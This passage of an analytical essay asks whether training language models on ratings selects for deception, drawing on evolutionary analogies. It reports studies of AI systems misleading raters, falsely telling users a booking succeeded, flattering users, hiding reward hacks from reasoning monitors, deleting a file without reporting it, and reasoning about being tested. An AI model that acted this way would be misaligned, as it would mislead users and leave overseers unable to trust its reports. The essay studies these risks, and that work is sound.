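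The training rewards were less exact. For the reading task, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's ratings of earlier arguments and the other on votes from a website where users compare answers from two chatbots. A program earned its reward by passing the two easiest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests of their own. This rule agreed with human verdicts almost as well as people agreed with each other (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63).

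Wen and colleagues then hired 35 people to judge the reading answers and ten programmers to judge the programs. The raters had three minutes for each answer and ten minutes for each program. They earned more for correct verdicts and did not know whether the model had produced an output before or after RLHF.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs accepted before RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted after RLHF |
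|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, chatbot votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training barely changed how often the outputs were correct, but the share of wrong outputs that raters accepted rose by 24.1 percentage points in the first reading experiment and by 18.3 in programming. The raters spent at least as long on outputs from the trained models as on outputs from before the training, so carelessness does not explain the rise.

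Before RLHF, the reading model also invented evidence, but this evidence was sometimes irrelevant, and the model might start by arguing for one answer and end by arguing for the other. After RLHF, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more plausible. One rater, shown made-up figures, wrote that "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct". The programs became harder to read, with fewer separate functions, so raters relied on their own simple tests, which faulty programs now often passed.

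A further experiment supports the view that the imperfect rewards caused the problem. When Wen and colleagues rewarded models for true correctness, the models became more accurate, and raters' acceptance of wrong outputs rose much less. Testing a claim about selection requires a comparison like this one, in which only the selector's information changed.

The study by Wen and colleagues is weaker evidence about intent. They tested a probe, a small program that reads a model's internal activity. A similar probe had almost perfectly recognised faulty code from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to sabotage programs, but on the models trained with RLHF, the probe did little better than chance. This result would be expected if the models had no internal sign of deceiving anyone, but a probe can also fail because it was built to detect the wrong sign.

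### Stories that the models never saw

Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll set out to build on this study and found serious faults in its code. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), they report that their copy of the reading model gave the same letter, always A or always B, for about 98% of questions. The code had cut each story to 482 tokens (words or parts of words), roughly a tenth of the average length. They asked GPT-4o, which could answer more than 90% of the questions from the full stories, whether the shortened versions still contained enough information, and its answer was no for 86–88% of the questions.

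The reward model was in a worse position to judge, because it received the question, the two answers and the model's argument, but none of the story. The model in training could seldom work out the right answer, and the reward model could not recognise it, so the reward model could reward little except how persuasive the argument sounded.

Chandna and colleagues repeated the experiment that used chatbot votes, but gave both models the full story. They also used a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed at about 50%, the level expected from guessing. The reward also rose, so higher reward now went with more accurate answers.

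Chandna and colleagues attribute the original problem entirely to the missing text, but their results do not quite show that. When they kept the newer model and put the faults back, accuracy stayed close to chance, as they expected, but it did not fall as the reward rose. They had defined reward hacking as a rise in reward with a fall in accuracy, so they concluded that it had already disappeared. The change of model or prompt must therefore have made some difference. Their definition would also exclude a model whose wrong arguments became more persuasive while its accuracy stayed the same, which is close to what Wen and colleagues had reported. Only human raters could have settled whether this had happened, and Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study.

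They also did not rerun the reading experiment that produced the 24.1-point rise, though its reward model had the same blind spot. They did not retrain the programming model, but they found that the code had cut short about a third of the programming problems and limited each solution to 384 tokens. That limit may have favoured dense programs, which are harder to check. The objection to the programming result is therefore weaker than the objection to the reading results, but it still leaves some doubt.

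Wen's team replied that they had deliberately limited the reward model's information, because real raters often lack the time to check a long document. The first author pointed to earlier research in which human judges had not seen the whole story. Chandna and colleagues answered that Wen's paper never mentioned this choice, and that the earlier judges had other sources of information. Their argument is stronger, because the human raters in Wen's study could consult the story, so the reward model had less information than the people it stood in for.

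The critics still accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and they say this has already happened in commercial systems trained on user feedback. They consider the risk plausible for future models and think the faults probably inflated the measured effect.

The study still shows that real people accepted more wrong answers after the model was trained, although nobody intended that result. It remains evidence that a reward based on too little information can select misleading answers, and the faults meant the reward was based on even less information than readers of the paper knew. It is no longer good evidence that ordinary RLHF does the same. In the corrected experiment, where the model could find the right answer and the reward model could check it against the story, training made the answers more accurate.

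### Learning from users' approval

A model usually has little information about paid raters, while users reveal a good deal about themselves in conversation. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models.

In one set of conversations, a user wanted to book something, such as a flight, but the booking tool returned an error that only the model could see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the model mentioned the error. Within a few rounds of training, the model began telling users that the booking had succeeded. Sometimes it instead acted as if it had not yet tried to book, or tried to talk them out of the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

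The original model had gone through safety training and behaved well in almost all of these situations. Nobody showed it how to lie, and training sampled its answers and reinforced those that earned good ratings, so training could build only on answers the model produced by chance. A false report of success is also a clear case of functional deception, because it earned a good rating by leading the user to respond as if the booking existed.

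Another experiment gives better evidence that the ratings were the cause. Simulated users told a therapy chatbot about harmful wishes, such as taking drugs. Only 2% of them rewarded the chatbot for encouragement, and the researchers gave these users traits that made them seem easily led. The model learned to encourage these users while still giving proper advice to the other 98%. A general decline in its behaviour cannot explain this difference. Encouragement need not deceive anyone, but the model also learned to leave out the harmful consequences.

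Williams and colleagues then had a second model review the conversations and discard those it judged harmful before they could be used for training. In the booking task, this stopped the false reports of success, but the trained model began discouraging users from booking, which the second model was less likely to detect. Weeding rice paddies by eye can similarly leave behind the weeds that look most like rice. The filter reduced harmful behaviour in many of the other tests.

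Adding ordinary safety examples helped little, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data. But they improved the models' scores on standard tests of flattery and offensive language, so a developer who relied on those scores would have underestimated the problem.

The researchers gave a trained therapy model a private scratchpad, which it had not had during training, to see how it would explain itself. In its notes, the model almost always justified harmful advice as being for the user's own good, and quite often expressed a willingness to manipulate the user for that purpose. Read literally, these notes describe an intention, but a model's written reasoning may not reflect what produced its answer. Williams and colleagues suggest that training had taught the model to find excuses for whatever earned reward. Their experiment therefore shows the effect of selection but does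 not rule out strategic reasoning.

The users in the study were also artificial, and the researchers designed their feedback to reward misbehaviour. The study therefore doesn't show how often real users reward a model for misleading them.

### The flattering version of GPT-4o

A real example came in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT. VentureBeat (2025) reported that the new version uncritically praised almost any idea a user proposed, however impractical or harmful. OpenAI withdrew it within days. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

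OpenAI later explained more fully that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to a passage quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, the changes had weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". The update had therefore shifted the balance from a part of the reward that restrained flattery towards one that favoured it.

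User approval also influenced the company's decision to release the model. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that some testers had found the model slightly "off", but that OpenAI launched it because users in a trial rated it well. This is selection between whole models, and it would favour a flattering one even if its training had involved no user ratings.

The evidence suggests that user feedback caused the flattery, but it isn't firm. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and said that changes to memory and fresher data might also have contributed. A convincing test would train the same model with and without the new reward. The flattery was functional deception to the extent that users approved of it because they took it for an honest opinion, though some may just have enjoyed it. We can explain why a model gives praise that earns approval without assuming that it had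 a plan, but an incident of this kind can't rule one out.

### Competing for buyers, voters and attention

Businesses and politicians may prefer to train a model on results instead of ratings. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, simulated this with two small models, Qwen and Llama. The models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about news stories. For each product, candidate or story, a model wrote two messages, and 20 simulated people voted on them. El and Zou then trained the model on only the winning message.

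This procedure is close to literal selection. The models had instructions to be truthful, and the audience saw the messages but not the facts behind them. Another language model later compared new messages with those facts and flagged false or misleading claims.

| Task | Model | Contests won against the original model | Misleading messages before training | Misleading messages after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
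| Sales | Qwen | 50.1% | 0.9% | 1.4% |
| Sales | Llama | 56.3% | 2.3% | 2.4% |
| Elections | Qwen | 52.4% | 5.7% | 7.0% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 55.4% | 1.7% | 4.0% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.8% | 7.8% | 6.6% |

Misleading messages became more common in five of the six cases. A second training method, which also taught the models to predict the audience's comments, produced similar results. It raised Qwen's rate on social media to 4.8%, an increase of 189%, but lowered Llama's to 5.5%.

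The relative increases exaggerate the results, since most messages contained no flagged claim. The paper's summary also pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but those figures come from different training methods. With the method that produced the larger sales gain, misrepresentation rose by only 5.7%, from 2.28% of pitches to 2.41%.

It is less clear that misleading claims spread because they won votes. Qwen's sales pitches became misleading more often but barely sold better, while Llama's posts attracted more engagement as they became more accurate. Some of the false claims also look like mistakes. One post raised a bombing's death toll from 78 to 80, which is unlikely to have made it more popular. Another message described a watch case as silicone when the product description did not mention silicone, a claim that could more plausibly have won votes.

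El and Zou also showed pitches to real people, who preferred those of a trained Llama model in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56%. This confirms that the training made the pitches more appealing, but not that false claims were the reason. To find out, researchers could check whether misleading messages won more of the votes during training. They could also train a model on messages picked at random, as a control like the group of moths that no jay hunted in Bond and Kamil's experiment, because training on its own output might make a model less careful however the messages are chosen.

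The experiment does not rule out planning. Each model wrote down some thoughts before its message, and training reinforced both the winning messages and the thoughts behind them. If a model had written that a false detail would impress buyers, and its pitch had won, training would have made both that reasoning and the false claim more likely.

### Shortcuts that went unmentioned

Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to look for cheating. This works only while the reasoning remains informative. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe how Google accidentally put that at risk in one training run by letting a penalty for taking shortcuts also affect the model's written reasoning.

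*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the accompanying safety report, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). Over the run, words related to reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, even though the model was not hacking less. Features of its solutions that tend to accompany hacking became 26% more common, and the share of hacks that it did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

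If those features are a fair guide to the number of hacks, about 11 of every 100 hacks went unmentioned at the start. By the end, there would have been 126 hacks for every original 100, with 46 unmentioned. The number of hidden hacks would have roughly quadrupled, while the number openly discussed would have fallen only from 89 to 80. The 61% figure measures the model's choice of words, so it exaggerates how many hacks had disappeared from view.

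In a similar Google run where the penalty could no longer affect the reasoning, the model continued to mention hacking about as often as before. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the model's silence about hacking, although the run was small and was not part of training any released model. The comparison is weaker evidence about why hacking itself increased.

A reasoning trace that doesn't mention hacking misleads anyone who takes the omission as a sign that the model did the work properly, much as a log with suppressed error messages misleads a rater. This is also a clear instance of Goodhart's law, since the reasoning became a less reliable indicator of hacking once it became a target of training.

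A model can gradually stop using incriminating words without planning to hide anything. Each time the model mentioned a shortcut, the penalty would have made it a little less likely to do so again. But Google's figures can't rule out that the model had also begun to conceal shortcuts deliberately. The accident made this harder to check, because researchers would normally look for such a plan in the model's written reasoning.

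Anthropic has had a similar accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that a technical error exposed about 8% of reasoning traces to the reward function (CoT stands for "chain of thought", a model's written reasoning). The error affected Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Redwood argues that this significantly reduces confidence that these models' reasoning would reveal an intent to misbehave. However, the exposure alone doesn't prove harm, and measuring its effect would require a comparison like Google's.

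### Cheating in newer models

Even a correct reward may not prevent this kind of behaviour. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes experiments in which models trained by reinforcement learning exploited flaws in their training environments, such as hidden correlations that gave them a shortcut. The experiments were presented at a conference in Seoul in 2026. Ofria's digital organisms had likewise got past an accurate measurement by exploiting a flaw in the test environment.

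In the IBM experiments, models could also apply these tricks to new tasks, and researchers could pass the tricks on to other models. A model may therefore mislead people in a way that its own rewards never favoured, which makes the cause harder to find.

Recent models differ widely in how often they cheat. In December 2026 the AI safety company Gray Swan published results from 25 scenarios, each repeated five times. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%. The seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic.

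Not all of this cheating was deceptive. Gray Swan counted any shortcut as cheating if it tampered with the scoring, defeated the purpose of the task or crossed a boundary. In one scenario, an agent that was asked to free storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion. Deleting the file was reckless, but only the failure to report it could have misled anyone.

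A rate of 0.8% shows that a highly capable model can complete such tasks with very little cheating, at least when tested, but not how OpenAI achieved this. The rewards may have been harder to exploit, later training may have discouraged cheating, or the model may have behaved better because it recognised the test. To separate these explanations, a developer could train copies of one model with rewards of differing accuracy, then compare their behaviour when they see no sign of being checked.

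## Is training a neural network the same kind of process as selection?

Birds eat the moths that match their background badly, and the survivors breed. Training, by contrast, usually involves only one language model, and a program adjusts its numbers slightly after each batch of answers. No answer dies or reproduces. Researchers still say that training "selects" behaviour, and for one simple kind of training this is exactly true, because the same equation describes the moths and the model. Real training departs from that equation in several ways. Some of them make deception less likely than the comparison with moths suggests, and others make it more likely.

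### The same equation

Suppose that a model can answer a request in a fixed number of ways. It has a score *y*ᵢ for each answer and gives answer *i* with probability

*p*ᵢ = e^(*y*ᵢ) / Σ e^(*y*ⱼ)

If the model gives answer *i* with probability *p*ᵢ, and that answer earns an average reward of *r*ᵢ, the model's overall average reward is *R* = Σ *p*ᵢ*r*ᵢ. Policy gradient methods, a common way to train models on rewards, change the scores in the direction that raises *R* fastest. That direction depends on how one measures the size of a change. Natural policy gradient, one of these methods, measures it by how much the model's behaviour changes. Each score then changes by η(*r*ᵢ − *R*), where η is the step size, so scores rise for answers that earn above-average rewards.

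Subtracting the same amount from every score has no effect on the probabilities, so after one step

new *p*ᵢ = *p*ᵢ e^(η*r*ᵢ) / Σ *p*ⱼ e^(η*r*ⱼ)

In *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs* (2025), each step of the rule multiplies the odds of answer *i* over answer *j* by e^(η(*r*ᵢ − *r*ⱼ)). In the moth example, survival rates of 60% and 50% multiplied the odds by 1.2 in each generation. If η is 1 and the two rewards are ln 0.6 and ln 0.5, the model's formula reduces to the moths' formula and gives the same factor of 1.2.

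With very small steps, the rule turns into

d*p*ᵢ/d*t* = *p*ᵢ(*r*ᵢ − *R*)

which is the replicator equation. Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Replicator Dynamics*, describe this equivalence as well known and base a training algorithm on it. *Wasserstein Flow Meets Replicator Dynamics* (2021) shows that an idealised version of PPO, a standard algorithm for RLHF, also approaches the replicator equation as its steps shrink, provided that its estimates of reward are accurate.

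Ordinary policy gradient measures a change by how far the scores move, which adds a factor of *p*ᵢ, so each score changes by η*p*ᵢ(*r*ᵢ − *R*). Hennes and colleagues point out that rare actions can therefore take a very long time to become common. If the rarer of two answers earns more, starting at one in a million instead of 1% makes it take about three times as long to reach 50% under the replicator equation, and more than 9,000 times as long under ordinary policy gradient.

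The ordinary rule also favours behaviour that is already common. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) proves that if two behaviours tie for the highest reward, the ratio of the initially more common one to the other increases. Under the replicator equation, the ratio would stay fixed. So if honest and misleading answers earn the same reward and the model starts out mostly honest, ordinary training should increase the ratio of honest to misleading answers.

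### What the equation leaves out

A neural network uses the same numbers to produce all its answers, so an adjustment that makes one answer more likely changes others too. In natural selection, by contrast, a moth's survival has no effect on the colour of its neighbours. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, writes that the first effect of training a model to act in a certain way is to make similar actions more likely in similar circumstances. A model rewarded for hiding a failed repair may therefore start to hide failed bookings, which no rater ever saw. Rewarding admissions of failure should have an equally broad effect, so sharing numbers between answers doesn't in itself make deception more likely.

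Training can also spread behaviour that nobody rewarded. Barzdukas and colleagues trained a small language model to answer as one of two characters at random. "Alice" correctly answered multiple-choice questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, while "Bob" did the reverse. The researchers then rewarded only correct answers to A questions, and the model came to answer as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on A questions and fell from 40% to zero on B questions, although the questions were the same apart from the label. Accuracy on B questions fell because the model now played the character who refused them, not because it had forgotten the answers.

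The researchers built this model to be a mixture of characters, so the experiment doesn't show that ordinary models are mixtures too. It does show how a habit can spread by accompanying something that earns reward, much as harmful beliefs did in Eicher's simulation. A misleading habit that spread this way would be a by-product rather than functional deception, because its effect on receivers would not have helped it spread.

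Training is also limited to rewarding answers the model actually gives. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) explains that a language model gives every permitted answer some probability, but that training uses a finite sample. An answer with a one-in-a-million probability has only about a 1% chance of appearing in a sample of 10,000 answers.

Research on training models to solve mathematics problems suggests that this limit matters in practice. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) reports that, in one set of contest problems, a model could already solve nearly all the problems before training that it could solve afterwards. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) examined the points in a model's answers where training had most changed its choice of the next token. Under one training method, only about 5% of the tokens that became the model's first choice had a probability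 below 1% before training, and under another almost none did. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) reports that rare correct solutions can become rarer, because training strengthens wrong answers that the model gives with more confidence. The replicator equation does not allow this, since any answer with above-average reward must become more common.

The same limit should apply to misleading answers. An elaborate trick may never appear in the sample, and training can't reinforce an answer the model never produces. This weakens the inference that a model will learn to deceive wherever deception would be rewarded. Ordinary excuses and exaggerations are much more likely to appear. Longer training may also lead to tricks the model wouldn't have produced at first, because each adjustment changes what it tries next. Small improvements could then accumulate, as they did in the moths that blue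 jays hunted on a screen.

### The penalty for drifting

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, explains that a model trained only to maximise a reward model's score may exploit the reward model's errors. RLHF therefore usually includes a penalty for drifting away from the model that training started with. The procedure maximises

average reward − λ × drift

where λ is the strength of the penalty. To measure drift, take the logarithm of how many times more likely the trained model makes an answer than the starting model did, and average this over the trained model's answers. This average is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence.

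Suppose that a model misleads with probability *p* and otherwise answers honestly, that the starting model misled with probability *q*, and that misleading earns Δ more on average. Apart from a constant, the procedure maximises

*p*Δ − λ[*p* ln(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*))]

The maximum is where a small change in *p* makes no difference, which gives

*p*/(1 − *p*) = *q*/(1 − *q*) × e^(Δ/λ)

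The final odds are thus the starting odds multiplied by e^(Δ/λ). *EXACT* (2026) proves the formula for any number of answers. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets it as updating beliefs, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. Shapira and colleagues applied the same formula to sycophancy, with β in place of 1/λ.

If a misleading answer starts with odds of one in a million and has a reward advantage of 1, the results are as follows:

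| Penalty strength λ | Factor e^(1/λ) | Final odds | Share of answers that mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 148 | 0.00015 | 0.015% |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 0.022 | 2.2% |
| 0.05 | 485 million | 485 | 99.8% |

Lowering the penalty from 0.1 to 0.05 makes the model almost always give an answer that it rarely gave before. A developer who had checked the model only at 0.1 would have had little warning of this change.

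The penalty works like a limit on how long selection can run. With fixed rewards, natural policy gradient reaches the same result without a penalty once its step sizes add up to 1/λ, where λ is the size of the penalty. The camouflaged moths, whose odds rose by a factor of 1.2 per generation, would need about 55 generations for their odds to grow by the same factor as under a penalty of 0.1, and about 110 for a penalty of 0.05.

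These figures describe the best possible result for the training objective. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that many practical algorithms only approximate that objective, and an answer with a one-in-a-million chance may never appear in the sample. However, the penalty gives little protection against very large errors in the reward. If a reward model overrated a one-in-a-billion answer by 3, the formula would give odds of about 10,000 to 1 in favor of that answer at a penalty of 0.1. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) argues that the penalty does not solve the problem when errors are heavy-tailed, meaning extreme errors are much more common than in a normal distribution.

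### Which differences matter for deception?

Developers choose what to reward and can change it, whereas nobody chose what birds would eat. The inference to deception is therefore weaker wherever developers notice the problem. OpenAI's researchers stopped the simulated hand from only appearing to grasp objects by helping people judge depth. In the formula, such a correction can make Δ negative, and misleading answers then disappear as fast as they would have spread. With a Δ of −1 and a penalty of 0.1, even odds would fall to about 1 in 22,000. But developers can correct only what they detect. Ofria decided which digital organisms to keep and wanted slow ones, yet fast ones got past his first two tests.

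Raters may also fail to adapt as predators do, which strengthens the inference. Mimics lose protection as they become common, but with a fixed reward model, the misleading answer in the table keeps its full reward advantage however common it becomes. Human raters can learn, but they often lack the feedback that birds get. A bird that attacks a striped insect soon finds out whether it was a wasp, while a rater who approves a disguised failure may never discover the mistake.

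Animals often have more young than can survive, but a training run has no such struggle for survival. This hardly matters for deception. The probabilities of a model's possible answers add up to one, so making one answer more likely makes others less likely, and the replicator equation requires no other competition. The difference does matter for claims about selfishness. Camouflage keeps a moth alive, but a misleading answer "benefits" a model only by earning reward, which makes similar answers more likely. The spread of such answers is therefore no evidence that the model will try to preserve itself.

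Language models also start with skill at deceiving, learned from human writing. They can flatter and make excuses before anyone rewards them for it, whereas a convincing mimic may take many generations to evolve because each improvement requires a suitable mutation. This head start raises the starting odds of a misleading answer. If those odds were 1 in 100 instead of 1 in a million, training would raise them to about 220 to 1 even at a penalty of 0.1. Human writing also contains plenty of honesty, and safety training can make lies even rarer. On balance, though, the starting point strengthens the inference, because selection needs only a few misleading answers to act on.

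Finally, developers select between whole models, as OpenAI did with the flattering version of GPT-4o. This resembles natural selection more closely than training does, since some models persist and others disappear, and it gives misleading traits another way to spread. But a single choice between models has a much weaker effect than training. If a developer trains eight models and releases the one that looks best, the choice can make a trait at most eight times as likely to appear in the released model, whereas the training in the table multiplied the odds by thousands or millions. The effect could build up over many generations of models if each inherited its predecessor's traits, for example by learning from its answers.

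### The dispute over evolutionary analogies

Some of the best-known arguments about AI and evolution concern an AI's goals or a possible takeover, and have little bearing on deception. Pope, for example, is responding to the idea of a "sharp left turn", in which an AI's abilities suddenly outpace the methods for keeping it aligned. People who expect this often cite human history, because human abilities grew enormously in a short evolutionary time.

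Pope replies that human abilities rose quickly because human evolution worked on two levels. Selection slowly changed people's genes, while each brain learned far faster during its lifetime. At two updates a second, a brain would make about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation. Almost all this learning was lost at death until culture allowed people to pass some of it on, which led to the rapid rise. AI developers do not train a system for billions of steps and then delete what it learned after making one small change to its design, so they have no similar loss of learning to prevent. For related reasons, Pope denies that we can use the gap between human values and genetic success to predict how far an AI's goals will depart from what its developers intended.

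Another objection is that evolution had no fixed target. It favoured first dark and then pale peppered moths, while a developer can keep rewarding the same thing. People also still have many of the desires that selection gave them, such as wanting to care for their children. On this view, the human example suggests that training will be fairly good at instilling whatever it consistently rewards. This is reassuring if the reward is right, but not if raters consistently approve of misleading answers.

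Neither argument counts against selected deception. The comparison with moths does not depend on evolution's two levels, because a moth's colour involves no learning within a lifetime. Pope advises checking whether the mechanism behind an evolutionary analogy is present in AI development. Here the mechanism is that behaviour becomes more common when it earns more reward, and Pope's own description of training includes it.

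Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that populations of AI systems will meet the three conditions for natural selection (variation, inheritance and differences in success) as companies and armies compete, and that selection will then favour selfish systems, whether or not they intend to be selfish. Either being useful or only appearing useful could help a system spread.

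That second trait is close to functional deception, and Hendrycks's argument for it is sound where users cannot tell the difference. He also suggests, less convincingly, that deceptive systems will become more common because people will not realise they are dangerous and so will be less likely to turn them off. But people have no reason to turn off harmless systems either, so deception would give an advantage only over openly dangerous systems. Hendrycks also cites Volkswagen, whose cars ran differently during emissions tests. The cars behaved much like Ofria's organisms, but the deception was intentional because the company installed the software that caused it.

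In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development may meet the three conditions but think Hendrycks draws the wrong conclusion. Blind selection tends to produce selfish creatures, but dog breeding also meets the conditions, and breeders have selected many dogs for obedience and low aggression. Boudry and Friederich compare AI systems to domesticated animals because people decide which ones to develop and release, and they expect developers to try to weed out deceitful systems. They add that domesticated does not mean safe, since people can breed dogs to fight and could design AI systems to kill. They agree with Hendrycks that systems that copied themselves and competed without human control would be a grave danger.

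Hendrycks anticipates part of this reply, arguing that people under competitive pressure often select whatever keeps them competitive, so their choices may not reflect what they would ideally want. Boudry and Friederich answer that competition need not make a technology less safe. Flying became safer while airlines competed, because investigators studied accidents and an unsafe airline could lose passengers who valued safety.

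Boudry and Friederich have the stronger argument about selfishness and dominance, as long as people control which systems persist. But this control does not prevent deception, which depends more on what the selector can see. A breeder who wants gentle dogs but observes them only at shows may end up with dogs that are gentle only at shows. Ofria controlled which of his organisms could reproduce, so they were domesticated in Boudry and Friederich's sense, but they still evolved to pass his test. The aviation example also depends on what people can see, because an airline can hardly hide a crash, whereas a user may never notice a misleading answer.

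Boudry and Friederich do not claim to have ruled this out. They set aside forms of AI deception that do not involve a gradual increase in selfishness, and acknowledge early signs of deceptive systems that nobody intended to build. Boudry still takes evolutionary risks seriously. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), he calls Darwinian selection "a proven mechanism for producing selfish and aggressive creatures" that works as well in computers as in living things. The debate continues, and in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* Boudry welcomes a new paper by three prominent researchers in evolutionary biology and AI.

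### When those being measured understand the measure

Teachers and bankers know how their employers judge them and can respond at once. In the simple model of training, however, an answer has to appear by chance and earn a reward before it becomes more common. So incentives can change people's behavior faster than selection changes a model's, and they can lead people to invent new tricks.

Training, however, can change a model more thoroughly than a bonus changes a banker. A banker who loses a bonus for refusing to cheat still has the same conscience the next day, whereas a lower reward for an honest answer makes a model slightly less inclined to give one, and training can adjust any part of the model. Bankers can also resign, complain to a regulator or talk to a journalist, which gives institutions a source of information that a training run may lack. The laboratories in Smaldino and McElreath's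 model are more like a training run in one respect, because careless methods spread among them without anyone responding to an incentive.

Some language models may be more like the bankers because they know about the measure. Barzdukas and colleagues cite research in which models reasoned about whether they were in training or a test, and about which behaviour a grader would probably score highest. Such a model could work out a misleading answer that would earn a high score and give it on the first attempt. Chance would then matter much less, because a model that understands how the grader works may easily find an answer that is extremely unlikely to appear at random. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* points out that almost identical behaviour in training can lead to radically different behaviour later, depending on the motive behind it. The replicator equation cannot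 distinguish between those motives, because it contains only the frequency of each behaviour and the reward it earns.

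## Does selected deception stay free of intent in a system that can reason?

In the booking experiment by Williams and colleagues, training on users' ratings led a model to report success after an error. Training responds to what a model writes, whatever the reason, so several different causes could produce the same false report.

It could be a habit. If messages of success usually followed the last step of a task in training, the model may produce one at that point whatever the booking tool returned. It could come from a sincere false belief, if the model has learned to treat that kind of error as harmless. The model might instead want a high reward and expect a report of success to earn one. Or it might have a long-term plan that depends on people continuing to use it, so that good ratings now help it pursue some other goal later. (Saying that a model "wants" or "believes" something is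 a way to summarise how its behaviour varies with its incentives and information. It implies nothing about consciousness.)

Whatever the cause, the report is functional deception if it persists because users take it to be true. A habit or an honest mistake involves no intention to deceive, while the long-term plan does. A wish for reward may or may not involve one. A model that expects a person to grade it may intend that person to believe the booking was made, but a model that expects a program to search its answer for the word "booked" need not intend anyone to believe anything.

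### What happens when conditions change

The four causes predict different behaviour in situations that training did not cover:

| Change in conditions | Habit | False belief | Wish for reward | Long-term plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model learns that graders will check with the airline | Still reports success | Still reports success | Admits failure | Admits failure |
| The model sees proof of the failure that graders will not see | Probably still reports success | Admits failure | Reports success | Reports success if good ratings help the plan |
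| The model is sure that nobody will grade its answer or train on it | Still reports success | Still reports success | Has no reason to lie | Lies only if that helps the plan |
| Developers offer a high reward for an act that would stop them releasing the model | No particular response | No particular response | Accepts | Refuses, to avoid losing its chance |

Researchers call the offer in the last row an honest test because the developers do give the reward. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* points out that a model may not trust the offer, since developers could interrupt the model as soon as it misbehaved and train against the misbehavior. So even a model that seeks only reward might refuse it.

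These predictions also describe pure cases. A habit can depend on a cue. Ofria's digital organisms, for example, stopped replicating only when they received the inputs used in the test. Similarly, a model that had learned to admit failure whenever a familiar checking program was running would look as if it were working out how to earn reward. A more informative test is to tell the model about a kind of check it has never encountered. A model acting from habit has no learned response to that, whereas one that is working out how to earn reward can adjust on its first attempt.

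### Stripes, false alarms and self-deception

Deceivers produced by natural selection vary widely in flexibility. A hoverfly's stripes stay the same whatever a bird has learned, but the fork-tailed drongo, whose false alarms scatter meerkats from their food, can change its tactics. Flower and colleagues (2014) followed wild drongos in the Kalahari Desert and found that the birds use both their own alarm calls and imitations of other species' calls. Animals that hear the same false alarm repeatedly begin to ignore it, but drongos often switch calls after a failed attempt, which makes the next attempt more likely to succeed.

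Flexible deception is not enough to show intent, in drongos or in AI models. A drongo could switch calls by following a simple rule, without understanding what a meerkat believes. It would repeat a call that worked and change one that didn't, and it could learn to do this from the food it gets. Researchers could test for understanding by letting a drongo watch another bird repeat a call until a group of meerkats ignored it. A drongo that understood why the meerkats ignored the call might avoid it from the start, while one that followed the rule would have to fail with it first.

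The biologist Robert Trivers proposed in 1976 that selection can also favour sincere false beliefs. People who knowingly lie may give themselves away through nerves or the effort of keeping a story straight, but people who believe the falsehood will not. Suppose that a successful exaggeration brings a benefit of 10, and that listeners see through 30% of people who knowingly exaggerate and 10% of those who believe what they say. Sincerity then raises the average benefit by 2, so selection would favour it if the average harm from acting on the false belief were less than 2.

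Peter Schwardmann and Joël van der Weele tested part of this theory in 2019 in two experiments with 688 people. After a difficult task, half of the participants learned that they could earn money by convincing others, in a short conversation, that they had done well. These participants then overrated their performance more than the rest did, even in private. When the researchers raised some people's confidence by giving them imprecise feedback, those people became more persuasive.

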